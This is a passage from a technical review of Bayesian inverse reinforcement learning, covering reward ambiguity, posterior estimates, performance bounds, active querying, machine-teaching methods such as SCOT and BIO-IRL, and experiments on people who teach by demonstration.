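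Using the MAP estimate doesn't remove the ambiguity either. In the corridor with the uniform prior, the softmax likelihood is highest at o = 1, where it has the same value for every k from 0 to 1, whatever the value of α. A and B are therefore both MAP estimates, though their optimal actions in state 4 are opposite. A Gaussian prior centred on zero breaks the tie in favour of k = 0, which is B up to scale. One centred on C would select C in the error-free limit. Ramachandran and Amir also caution that a MAP estimate represents the posterior poorly when the posterior has several peaks, which they think is typical in IRL.

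Choi and Kim's experiments favour the MAP estimate. They used gridworlds of 576 and 1,024 states, with ten trajectories of 50 steps. With the correct Gaussian prior, the MAP policy lost less than the policy for the posterior mean in all four settings where they ran both. In one setting the losses were 0.16 for MAP and 2.21 for the mean, and in the other three they were close. With a uniform prior, MAP did better in three of the four. By Theorem 3, an exact posterior mean should have the lower loss on average if the model is right, so the sampler probably hadn't converged or α didn't match the expert. The results are a good practical reason to use MAP in large problems, but they aren't evidence about rewards that have the same likelihood.

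### A prior on how good the demonstrator is

Both estimates so far rely on the softmax. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) calls the 2007 likelihood ad hoc and gives α a prior of its own, so that the learner infers the demonstrator's reliability along with the reward. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, go further and offer a model without a softmax, which they consider awkward and hard to justify. They find it more natural for the designer to say how close to optimal the demonstrator's policy probably is. Their procedure has four steps:

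1. Start with a prior over policies and update it on the demonstration. No reward is involved yet.
2. Choose a prior for ε, a limit on how much return the demonstrator's policy loses. An exponential prior, for instance, makes large losses improbable.
3. Sample policies from the first step and calculate the loss of each one under every candidate reward.
4. For each policy and each ε, spread the probability over the rewards under which the policy loses less than ε, then average the results.

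For a finite set of candidate rewards, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf bound the number of samples needed to estimate values accurately. Their method handles several demonstrators with different goals. When the demonstrations were long, it was much more efficient in their tests than sampling rewards from the prior, because it draws policies directly from the posterior.

In the corridor, suppose every policy is equally probable before the observation and ε is very small. Observing "left" in state 2 narrows these to four policies. If we drop the one that moves back and forth between states 3 and 4, the other three each have probability 1/3. If rewards are uniformly distributed within each policy's set, the mean reward is (0.646, 0.513).

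From state 4, going left is now worth 0.523 and going right 0.513, so the learner still goes left, even though right is the optimal action there with probability two thirds. Under Theorem 3, the choice also depends on how much value a mistake would lose, and wrongly going right loses more on average than wrongly going left.

With this approach, the designer chooses a number that is easier to interpret than α, but the evidence is still missing. If the prior over policies treats states separately, seeing an action in state 2 doesn't change the probabilities of the actions in states 3 and 4. A prior that linked the states could generalise from one to another, but the designer would have to justify the link.

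### Is a wide posterior a fault?

The flat likelihood arguably reflects what the learner doesn't know. If the demonstrator simply performs the task and its starting state doesn't depend on its reward, an error-free agent would go left from state 2 under both B and C, so that action is not evidence for one over the other. A method with a narrower posterior, such as BIO-IRL, needs a further assumption about the demonstrator.

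In their 2026 paper on Q-based variational IRL, Bajgar and colleagues test whether such posteriors are as uncertain as they should be. In each of 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds, a softmax expert gave five demonstrations of five steps each, which covered at most 25 of the 64 states. For each state, each method calculated an interval that should contain the true reward with 90% probability. The intervals from Bajgar and colleagues' earlier sampler contained the true reward 88.8% of the time, and those from their new, faster method 90.1%. AVRIL's intervals contained it only 52.1% of the time, so AVRIL was badly overconfident.

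In the same test, even with so little coverage, acting on the mean reward scored 75.4 with the earlier sampler and 70.8 with the new method, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 100. Under the posterior, the optimal policy for the true reward has an expected return of only 64.0, compared with 112.1 for the policy obtained with the sampler. This is because the optimal policy doesn't avoid states that the expert never covered, where the posterior still gives some probability to negative rewards.

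Intervals like these are reliable only when the true rewards come from the learner's prior distribution. In the corridor, the 68% for going left everywhere is right if the true values of o and k come from a uniform distribution over the square. Otherwise it may be far off, and more demonstrations from state 2 would do little to correct it. The defence therefore applies to the likelihood but not to the prior, and a planner can't determine from the final probabilities alone which of them the data support.

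A wide posterior is still useful, because the learner can use it to estimate how badly its policy might do. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds*, Brown and Niekum bound this loss by sampling rewards from the BIRL posterior, calculating a given policy's loss under each one, and sorting the losses. The 0.95 Value at Risk is the loss that the policy exceeds under only 5% of the posterior. To allow for the limited number of samples, they pick a slightly higher position in the sorted list, so the bound on this quantile holds with 95% confidence.

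On 200 random 9-by-9 gridworlds, the bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine, and it was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of cases. An earlier bound by Syed and Schapire, which doesn't use a posterior, was 143 after one demonstration and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee 0.94.

A driving-simulator experiment ranked three policies using a single demonstration of safe driving. The bound was 0.85 for a safe policy, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound based on feature counts ranked the safe policy last, because that policy preferred the right lane and so used the lanes differently from the demonstrator.

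The bound can also be used to adjust the policy. In one small grid, the demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones, but not by how much. The maximum likelihood policy treated red cells as only marginally worse. A policy adjusted to lower the Value at Risk avoided them, which would limit the loss if they were much worse.

The bound depends on α. When the demonstrator chose at random 20% of the time, α values between 1 and 10 gave accurate bounds, but at 50 the learner treated the random choices as deliberate and often underestimated its loss. The bound also depends on the prior. For the corridor learner that goes left everywhere, the 0.95 Value at Risk bound from state 4 is 0.22, but the loss is 0.26 if the true reward is C scaled down to fit the square. The posterior probability of a loss that large is only 2%, but that figure comes from the area of a region in a square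 that the designer chose.

### Asking in the right state

Better data can separate the rewards without any change to the likelihood. In the corridor, one question may be enough. If the learner asks what the agent would do in state 4, it assigns "left" a probability of 68%. In the error-free limit, the answer "left" leaves only the policy that goes left everywhere, while "right" leaves the other two consistent policies with 50% each. After "right", the mean reward is (0.635, 0.635), so the learner is indifferent in state 3, and a second question there would settle the policy.

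*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses the Value at Risk to choose which state to query. Its method, ActiveVaR, finds the optimal policy for the MAP reward and calculates that policy's Value at Risk from each state. It queries the human for the correct action in the riskiest state, updates the posterior, and repeats until the risk is below a chosen threshold in every state. For the learner that goes left everywhere in the corridor, the Value at Risk is 0.22 in state 4, 0.08 in state 3 and 0 in state 2, so ActiveVaR would query state 4.

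In 8-by-8 gridworlds with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced policy loss faster than querying the expert in the states where its action was most uncertain. Uncertainty about an action may have little effect on that loss. In one example, several states lead to a blue cell that the agent can't avoid. Querying by action uncertainty keeps returning to those states, while ActiveVaR moves on to a cell that the agent can avoid.

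Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify weaknesses in these rules. ActiveVaR can select a state because the policy loses a lot from there, even when the mistake comes later on the path, where a query would be more useful. A rule based on the uncertainty of the next action can fail completely. Their example has a "jail" state that the agent can't leave and where all actions are equally good. The softmax expert acts at random there, so its actions stay unpredictable however much the learner knows. The rule therefore selects the jail for every query, and the learner learns nothing from the answers.

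An alternative, PAC-EIG, is designed to learn a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that it loses less than ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. For every state and alternative action, the method labels the learner's choice as correct, approximately correct or wrong by at least ε(1 − γ). It then selects the state where a demonstration should provide the most information about these labels.

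The proof that this works has three steps. If no policy meets the guarantee yet, there must be some state where the learner's choice has a reasonable chance of being clearly wrong. A softmax expert behaves differently in that state depending on whether the choice is right, so watching it there yields at least some minimum amount of information. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so only a finite number of such questions can be needed on average. With |S| states and |A| actions, the bound on the expected number is

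4 h |A|² (|A| − 1)³ |S| / [δ (1 − exp(−α(1 − γ)ε))²]

where h is at most log(3) × |S| × |A| × (|A| − 1).

This is the first such guarantee for active IRL with an expert who makes mistakes, but the number of questions it gives is far too large to use for planning. For the corridor's three non-terminal states, with α = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 350,000.

The method needed far fewer questions in experiments. On 10-by-10 grids with random rewards and two possible starting states, a version that gives more weight to the states the policy visits often reached zero loss within 50 questions. It also met the guarantee with ε and δ at 0.1. ActiveVaR did worse on these grids but roughly matched the new methods on 8-by-8 grids where every state was a possible start. All the environments were small grids, and the method assumes the learner knows α.

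The 2026 method lets active learning work in larger problems. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with continuous states, Bajgar and colleagues gave the learner one full trajectory and then let it request ten-step segments from 100 candidate starting points. Choosing these points by ActiveVaR or by expected information about the reward worked substantially better than choosing at random. In the gridworlds, a learner that used AVRIL's overconfident posterior stopped improving after about ten queries, because a posterior that is too narrow no longer gives the learner a good basis for choosing queries.

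### Changing the environment

Sometimes the learner can't choose where the demonstrator starts but can change the surroundings. Suppose the agent always starts in state 2 and the learner moves the black end directly beside it. An agent with reward B still goes left, but one with reward C now goes right, so one more observation separates them. If the agent goes right, the only remaining policy is the one that goes right in states 3 and 4 of the original corridor. If it goes left, the posterior gives 81% to the policy that goes left everywhere and 19% to the one that goes right only in state 4.

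Amin and Singh intersect the sets of rewards consistent with observed behavior in different environments. They call the ambiguity this removes experimental unidentifiability, and distinguish it from representational unidentifiability, which concerns only the reward's scale and zero point. If the learner can use only a fixed list of environments, repeatedly choosing the most informative one is within logarithmic factors of the best possible strategy.

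*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which experts who share a reward but face different dynamics reveal that reward up to an added constant. The learner needs at least two experts, in sufficiently different environments. A weaker condition is enough if the learner only has to act well in new environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that within a single task, the reward remains unidentifiable even if a human actively helps the learner, as in cooperative IRL.

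### Comparing trajectories

People can also compare two trajectories instead of demonstrating one. The usual likelihood is again a softmax, this time over the returns G₁ and G₂ of the two trajectories:

P(first preferred|R) = exp(αG₁) / [exp(αG₁) + exp(αG₂)]

Suppose someone prefers walking from state 4 to the orange end over stepping into the black end. At α = 10, this preference has probability 0.9997 under B, 0.13 under A and 0.05 under C, so it favours B over C by about 19 to one. The comparison separates B from C because the two trajectories end in different places. If both reached the orange end, k would cancel and B and C would remain tied.

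This likelihood needs only the returns of existing trajectories, so the learner doesn't have to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) could therefore draw tens of thousands of rewards in minutes on a consumer laptop, in visual tasks where solving for Q* even once can take hours or days. It also calculated the kind of bounds on policy performance described above. The later version, Bayesian REX, drew 200,000 samples and learned to play five Atari games from ranked demonstrations. According to *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), Bayesian REX did better than a maximum likelihood version on three of the five games, and its policies could outperform the demonstrator.

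### Inferring the objectives of language models

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to language models. They want to infer the objective a model was trained on, and treat ambiguity about the reward as the central difficulty. In their setup, the prompt is the state and the whole completion is a single action, so there is no later behaviour to plan for. The reward is a weighted sum of features from a fixed encoder.

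Bou and colleagues' main test case is a model trained to be less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward. For each prompt, they pair a completion from this model with one from the original model and assume that the expert prefers the trained model's completion. The likelihood is a softmax over the two completions' rewards, and the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero. They add the evidence in rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior. They report that the posterior contracts over the rounds and interpret this as a systematic reduction in ambiguity.

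The size of the posterior can understate ambiguity, however, because the approximate posterior is a Gaussian in which every weight is independent. Suppose two features, say politeness and length, always change together in the data. The comparisons then determine the sum of their weights, but the difference stays as uncertain as it was under the prior. An approximation with independent weights can't represent this and makes both weights look nearly certain. A shrinking posterior could thus hide the fact that the data fail to separate some rewards. How much this matters depends on how strongly the encoder's features are correlated.

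Bou and colleagues also use the posterior to flag unfamiliar prompts, where the inferred reward may not be trustworthy, and to detect when a reward relies on irrelevant keywords. Finally, they train the original model on the posterior mean reward, and toxicity falls about as much as when they train on the classifier itself. This is good evidence that the inferred reward works for prompts like those in the test, but a reward that differed from it only on other kinds of prompt could do equally well.

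## A likelihood that also scores how informative the demonstration is

More questions, changed environments and comparisons give the learner new data. If the demonstrator is teaching, the learner can also learn more from the data it already has. A teacher chooses what to show, so the demonstrations it did not choose are evidence too. In the corridor, an agent that wanted to teach reward B could have started in state 4 and gone left, which would have ruled out both A and C. Its choice to start in state 2 is therefore evidence against B.

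### A teacher in the corridor

*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) turns this idea into a likelihood. In one example, a teacher thinks of a rectangle and marks points on a board as inside or outside it. Any two points inside the rectangle are correct examples, but two in opposite corners are much more helpful than two near the middle. A learner who expects help can guess the smallest rectangle that contains both points. If the points had been chosen at random, the true rectangle could easily be much larger.

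Their teacher prefers demonstrations that make the learner believe the right hypothesis:

P(teacher shows d | h) ∝ [learner's probability of h after seeing d]ⁿ

These probabilities sum to 1 over all the demonstrations the teacher could have given. The larger n is, the more strongly the teacher favours the most helpful ones. Shafto and colleagues set n to 1.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, apply the same kind of model to learning rewards. Their literal learner assumes, as standard BIRL does, that the demonstrator simply performs the task. Their pedagogic learner assumes that the demonstrator chose the demonstration to inform a literal learner.

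For the corridor, suppose A, B and C are the only candidates and are equally probable. The agent never errs, and shows one action from state 2, 3 or 4. With n = 1, the calculation gives:

| Demonstration | Literal posterior (A, B, C) | Teacher with A shows it | Teacher with B | Teacher with C | Pedagogic posterior (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left in 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/6 | 2/9 | 4/11, 3/11, 4/11 |
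| left in 3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2/9 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/5, 3/5, 0 |
| right in 3 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/9 | 0 | 4/9 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 |
| left in 4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| right in 4 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |

In the column for B, the three demonstrations that B allows would lead a literal learner to believe B with probability 1/3, 2/3 and 1. These add up to 2, so the teacher shows "left" in state 2 with probability (1/3)/2 = 1/6. Half the time it starts in state 4, where one action identifies B with certainty. Teachers with A or C have no demonstration that identifies their reward with certainty, so they show "left" in state 2 more often, with probability 2/9. Bayes' rule then changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 1/3 each to 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11.

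The shift is small because a teacher with n = 1 often picks unhelpful demonstrations. At n = 4, teachers whose rewards are A, B and C show "left" in state 2 with probability 0.124, 0.010 and 0.045, and the posterior becomes about 0.69, 0.06 and 0.25. This changes which way the learner goes from state 4. A literal learner with these three candidates has a mean reward of (1, 0.70), so it goes left to collect 0.81. The pedagogic learner's mean is (1, 0.97), so it goes right and gets nothing if the true reward is B.

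At n = 4, the learner favours A because A is hard to teach. An agent with reward A is indifferent in state 3, and no single action can show indifference. The best its teacher can do is go right in state 4, after which a literal learner gives A probability 1/2. "Left" in state 2 is not much worse, since the learner then gives A probability 1/3. The inference depends entirely on comparing small probabilities. A demonstrator that started in a random state and simply did the task would show "left" in state 2 a third of the time. That is more than five times as often as these teachers do on average, so the observation is also evidence that the demonstrator is not teaching.

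The model of Shafto and colleagues continues past one round, until another round changes nothing. Its teacher expects a learner who knows about the teaching, and that learner expects such a teacher. With n = 1, the corridor posterior converges to about 0.38 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.44 for C, so B falls further and C overtakes A.

### The smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a task

The corridor has only five demonstrations to compare. In a larger task, a learner that reasons about teaching needs an efficient way to work out what a good teacher would show. Researchers call this problem machine teaching: finding the smallest training set from which a given learner reaches the right answer. Brown and Niekum state it for IRL as

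minimise the size of D, such that the policy loss of the reward inferred from D is at most ε

The size of the demonstration can be the number of state-action pairs or the number of trajectories. The learner only has to find a reward that leads to good behaviour, not the teacher's exact reward.

Cakmak and Lopes had already proposed a method based on the volume of rewards consistent with a demonstration. For each possible start state, the teacher works out the trajectory it would follow and estimates the volume that would remain. It adds the trajectory that leaves the smallest volume, then repeats the search.

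They tested this on small navigation maps. In one task, two goals were equally valuable, much like reward A. The method started its demonstrations near the midpoint between the goals, where the agent's choice is most informative about their relative value. It also needed more than one demonstration, because an agent that walks to one goal might only be avoiding the other. Learners that saw demonstrations from random start states needed about eight times as many to do equally well in the two-goal tasks, and about 16 times as many in the single-goal tasks. Only five of 40 participants found the best demonstrations without advice, compared with 17 of 40 with advice.

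Cakmak and Lopes's proof shows that the greedy search finds a set that removes at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the volume that the best set of the same size would remove. If the best set removes almost everything, the greedy one might still leave more than a third. Cakmak and Lopes state the guarantee for the negative of the remaining volume instead of the volume removed. Taken literally, their inequality would mean the greedy set does better than the best possible set.

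Brown and Niekum raise three other problems:

- A small volume doesn't guarantee a small policy loss, so someone has to tune the stopping threshold for each task.
- Random sampling estimates volumes poorly when there are many features.
- The method can stop much too early when two actions tie.

The corridor illustrates the last problem. Suppose the true reward is A, and each demonstration is a single step. If the teacher shows both "left" and "right" in state 3, the learner infers o ≥ k and k ≥ o, so o = k. These rewards form a line, which has no area, so the method finds no remaining uncertainty and stops. But the line contains (−1,−1) as well as (1,1). An agent with reward (−1,−1) should avoid both ends, and in state 2 it should go right.

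### Set-cover optimal teaching

Brown and Niekum's own method, Set Cover Optimal Teaching or SCOT, avoids volumes altogether. It looks for demonstrations that imply every half-space in the behavioural equivalence class of the teacher's policy. Finding the fewest such demonstrations is a version of the set cover problem, where the aim is to cover every item on a list with as few of the available sets as possible. SCOT works as follows:

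1. Find the optimal policy for the teacher's reward and its expected feature counts.
2. List the half-spaces that define the policy's equivalence class.
3. Remove the redundant ones. A linear program checks whether each inequality already follows from the others.
4. Generate trajectories from every start state and work out which half-spaces each one implies.
5. Pick the trajectory that covers the most uncovered half-spaces, and repeat until none are left.

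In the corridor, the inequalities o ≥ 0 and k ≤ 0.81o define B's policy. A trajectory from state 4 passes through every state on its way to the orange end and implies both inequalities, so SCOT needs only that trajectory. C's policy requires o ≥ 0.81k and k ≥ o. The first comes from going left in state 2 and the second from going right in state 3. No trajectory includes both moves, so SCOT needs two to teach C.

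The method solves for an optimal policy only once, and it always terminates on a finite problem. Its approximation guarantee is weaker than the (1 − 1/e) factor that Brown and Niekum state for SCOT relative to the smallest teaching set. That factor applies when the number of trajectories is fixed and the aim is to cover as many half-spaces as possible. To cover all of them, a greedy method may need more trajectories than the optimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of half-spaces. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) gives a logarithmic bound of this kind for a learner that copies actions instead of inferring a reward. It also proves that finding the smallest teaching set for that learner is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method probably doesn't exist.

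The theorem's second gap is its assumption that a BIRL learner extracts the same half-spaces from a demonstration as the teacher. The learner instead uses the Q* of each candidate reward. Suppose the true reward is D and demonstrations are single steps. SCOT may then choose "right" in states 2 and 3, because states 3 and 4 imply the same half-space. For an error-free BIRL learner, the reward (−1,−4) still has a likelihood of 1/2, compared with 1 for D, although an agent with reward (−1,−4) would never enter the black end. Showing "right" in state 4 instead of state 3 would have ruled out (−1,−4).

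SCOT did very well in practice. Brown and Niekum compared it with the volume method on 20 random 9-by-9 gridworlds with eight features, where each demonstration was one state-action pair:

| Method | Pairs shown | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.420% | 568 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.642% | 10,291 |
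| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.667% | 1 |
| SCOT, redundant half-spaces kept | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.617% | 12 |
| Random pairs | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.123% | 0 |

Some of the difference between SCOT and the volume method arises because SCOT shows about twice as many pairs. The random pairs are a fairer comparison because their number is close to SCOT's. They already reduce the policy loss to 0.015, but the learner still acts wrongly in about 10% of states, compared with less than 1% for SCOT. In another test, on 6-by-6 grids, the volume method kept showing too few demonstrations with ten or more features, even when the teacher's policy had no ties.

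SCOT can also be a benchmark for active learning. On 100 random 10-by-10 grids, Brown and Niekum compared three query rules with random queries and with SCOT's sequence. All the rules did about equally well at first. Querying the state with the most uncertain action ended up no better than random queries, while querying by Value at Risk came close to SCOT. SCOT is greedy, so a better sequence could exist, although Brown and Niekum describe it as a lower bound on the number of queries.

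### The information gap

BIO-IRL, short for Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL, uses SCOT inside the likelihood. For each candidate reward R, the learner asks what a teacher with that reward would have shown, and compares it with what the demonstrator did show. The likelihood is

P(D|R) ∝ exp(−λ × infoGap(D,R)) × Π P(a|s,R)

where the product is the standard softmax over the demonstrated pairs. The parameter λ is the learner's confidence that the demonstrations are informative. At λ = 0 the first factor is 1 for every reward, and the method is ordinary BIRL.

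To calculate infoGap, the learner:

1. finds the optimal policy for R and the half-spaces that define its equivalence class
2. finds the half-spaces that the actual demonstrations imply under that policy
3. runs SCOT for that policy and keeps as many trajectories as the demonstrator gave
4. scores how closely the half-spaces from each set of demonstrations match the full list
5. takes the absolute difference between the two scores.

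The score in step 4 compares half-spaces by the angles between their normal vectors, which are perpendicular to their boundaries. The similarity of two normal vectors is 1 minus the angle between them as a fraction of 180°. The algorithm matches each normal vector from the demonstrations with the closest unused one on the full list, adds up the similarities, and divides by the length of that list. A set of demonstrations that implies every half-space on the list, and no others, scores 1.

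Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the extra term lies between exp(−λ) and 1. At λ = 1 it can change the ratio of two rewards' likelihoods by a factor of at most about 2.7. At λ = 10 the limit is about 22,000, and at λ = 100 it is more than 10⁴³.

The additional computation is moderate, because calculating the feature counts takes less work than the planning BIRL already does. The sampler can also reuse the half-spaces as long as the optimal policy stays the same.

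### The experiments with BIO-IRL

Brown and Niekum first test BIO-IRL on the small Markov chain they use to illustrate the equal likelihoods. Its states are orange, white or black, and the learner sees one trajectory. With α = 100, BIRL gives a likelihood of 1.0 to every reward whose optimal policy is consistent with that trajectory. With both λ = 1 and λ = 10, BIO-IRL gives the highest likelihood to the policy for an agent that likes orange and black equally and prefers both to white. They argue that an informative teacher who always preferred black would have started at the left end and walked all the way to the right.

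The second test is a ball-sorting task in which a ball starts somewhere on a table and has to go into one of four bins at the corners. The reward has five features, one for each bin and one for the table. The main text gives 25 start positions, but the figure caption and the appendix give 36, in a 6-by-6 grid. Brown and Niekum drew 50 random rewards, used SCOT to generate demonstrations for each, and gave them to BIRL and BIO-IRL one at a time, with α and λ both set to 100. BIO-IRL needed fewer demonstrations than BIRL to learn a good policy, as measured by both wrong actions and lost value.

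At λ = 100, a difference of 0.1 in infoGap changes the likelihood ratio by a factor of about 22,000. The learner in this test therefore treated its demonstrator as almost certainly an ideal teacher.

### BIO-IRL in the corridor

Applying the algorithm to "left" in state 2 gives the following values for the three candidates. The calculation for A follows Brown and Niekum's assumption that an agent takes tied actions equally often.

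| Candidate | SCOT's first trajectory | Score of "left" in 2 | Score of SCOT's choice | infoGap | Posterior, λ = 1 | Posterior, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | from 3, going left | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| B | from 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| C | from 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.96 |

B does worst again, because its teacher could have covered both half-spaces by starting in state 4. But BIO-IRL strongly favors C at λ = 10, whereas the pedagogic learner with n = 4 favored A, because the two methods measure informativeness differently. BIO-IRL compares the demonstration with everything that defines C's policy, and going left in state 2 supplies half of that information by ruling out rewards like D. The pedagogic calculation had only A, B and C as candidates, so its teacher gained nothing by ruling out D. If we add D to that calculation with n = 1, the posterior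 for A, B and C becomes 0.37, 0.22 and 0.41, even though D itself has a posterior probability of zero. In standard BIRL, adding a candidate that the data rule out never changes the ratios between the others.

The evidence against B holds under every version of the teacher considered here, but the choice between A and C depends on details of the teacher, some of which are arbitrary. For example, SCOT could equally have started C's lesson in state 3, since both trajectories cover one half-space. C's infoGap would then be about 0.14 instead of 0. The ranking would stay the same, but C's likelihood at λ = 10 would fall by three quarters.

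### What the extra factor can and cannot separate

After its first step, infoGap uses only the optimal policy for R. Two rewards with the same optimal policy have the same infoGap, so the factor can't change their relative probability. For example, BIO-IRL leaves B and (1,0.5) tied at any λ in the error-free limit, which does no harm until the environment changes.

A teacher can address this by demonstrating in more than one environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends SCOT in this way with HSCOT, which first picks environments that impose different constraints on the reward, then picks feedback within each one that takes little effort to give. Learners taught by HSCOT had substantially lower regret in new environments than learners whose teacher spread the same feedback budget uniformly.

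Larian and colleagues also compare types of feedback. With five queries of each type, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards, because a demonstration implies many inequalities, while a comparison of trajectories implies only one. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set, because they can rank trajectories that an optimal agent would never follow. Even unlimited feedback in one environment left some ambiguity about the reward.

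Another difficulty is that the factor isn't normalised. To make it a probability, we would have to divide it by its sum over all the demonstrations the teacher could have given. Like Z, that sum depends on the reward, so it doesn't cancel. In the corridor at λ = 1, the factors for trajectories from states 2, 3 and 4 are 0.61, 0.61 and 1 under B, which total 2.21. Under C they are 1, 0.87 and 0.88, which total 2.75. Dividing by these totals reduces the preference for C over B from 1.65 to 1.33. The unnormalised factor gives extra weight, before the learner has seen any demonstration, to rewards under which most demonstrations look about as informative as SCOT's choice.

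Because infoGap is an absolute difference, it also penalizes a demonstrator for being more informative than expected. The value of 0.87 reflects this penalty, because under C the trajectory from state 3 scores 0.64, which is higher than the 0.5 for the trajectory that SCOT picked first.

Despite both problems, BIO-IRL can still rank rewards usefully, and summing over every possible set of demonstrations would be impractical in most tasks. But its output is a score, so the learner shouldn't treat the resulting posterior as a calibrated probability, for example when calculating a bound on policy loss.

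The ball-sorting results also come from the situation that suits BIO-IRL best. SCOT generated the demonstrations, and BIO-IRL uses SCOT to predict what a teacher would show. When BIO-IRL evaluates the true reward, the predicted demonstrations are the same as the ones it received, so infoGap is zero at every stage. BIO-IRL usually penalizes other rewards. The experiment confirms that knowing exactly how the teacher chooses demonstrations helps, but Brown and Niekum did not test BIO-IRL on demonstrations from people or from an agent that simply performed the task. They leave it to future work to estimate how informative a demonstrator is.

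## Whether demonstrators teach or only perform the task

A learner that treats a demonstration as a lesson can draw conclusions from what the demonstrator left out. Those conclusions are sound only if the demonstrator was trying to teach and did so in roughly the way the learner's model predicts. Experiments show that people change their behaviour when they are teaching, but it is much less clear that a learner gains anything by assuming that a demonstrator is teaching.

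### Showing compared with doing

*Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) extended the teaching model of Shafto and colleagues from single examples to whole trajectories. The observer infers the reward from the trajectory as in standard BIRL, and a demonstrator who is showing the task favours trajectories that would lead this observer to the true reward. The model predicts that a teacher will prefer some trajectories over others that perform the task equally well. Suppose two routes to goal X are equally short, but someone heading for goal Y would be less likely to take the second one. The second route is then better evidence for X, so a teacher should prefer it.

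The first experiment tested this prediction on a grid with three possible goals. Sixty people took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and Ho and colleagues excluded one from the analysis because of missing data. Participants in the "Do" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while those in the "Show" group earned one that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, the Show group took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of three trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for the Do group. For the third goal the model predicted no difference, yet the Show group swerved more often on the way there. The swerving may have been a signal too, but the researchers noticed it only when they looked at the paths afterwards.

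The second experiment was closer to the problem of inferring a reward. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. Reaching the goal was worth 10 points. Another 60 people first practised working out which colours were safe and using that knowledge on a new grid. The Do group then crossed the grid, knowing which colours were safe. The Show group did the same, but knew that another person would watch and apply the lesson elsewhere, and that their own bonus would increase if that person did well.

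The Do group took efficient routes. The Show group wandered across several safe colours and sometimes looped back and forth between them:

| Average for the 58 people analysed | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after the first | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Number of times a state was revisited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

The two groups won about the same number of points, so the extra signalling cost the Show group nothing measurable.

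Ho and colleagues then gave the trajectories to maximum likelihood IRL, which does not account for teaching. Overall, the algorithm recovered the true reward more accurately when demonstrators were showing the task than when they were only doing it.

For example, suppose an agent in the corridor with reward B starts in state 2, walks right to state 4, then turns round and walks back to the orange end. At α = 10, a standard BIRL learner with A, B and C as equally probable candidates gives B a probability of 65% after this detour, compared with 35% after a single step left. The first two steps look like mistakes under B, but turning round in state 4 is correct under B and would be a mistake under A or C. The detour helps the learner identify B only because the softmax allows for errors. In the error-free limit, the detour has zero probability under A, B, C and D, so the learner can't use it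 to choose between them.

BIO-IRL assumes a different kind of teaching, in which the demonstrator picks a good starting state and then follows the optimal policy. The people in these experiments chose their path but not their starting state, and they taught by taking routes that an efficient agent wouldn't take. Few participants in Cakmak and Lopes's study found the best demonstrations without advice. So there is good evidence that people try to be informative, but little that they do it in the way BIO-IRL assumes.

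### When observers know that they are watching a lesson

If the demonstrator is teaching, an observer who knows this should learn more than one who doesn't. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, tested this by showing the coloured-tile trajectories to new participants, who judged whether each colour was safe. They told only some participants beforehand that the demonstrator was deliberately communicating.

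Most of the gain in accuracy came from the demonstrator's behaviour. Watching a Show trajectory instead of a Do trajectory multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5, while being told that the demonstration was communicative multiplied them by only 1.14. But being told this raised observers' confidence by 3.6 points, about as much as the 3.3 points from watching a Show trajectory, and there was no sign that the increase was limited to cases where the demonstrator really was teaching. Believing that they are watching a lesson may therefore raise observers' confidence by more than the extra accuracy justifies.

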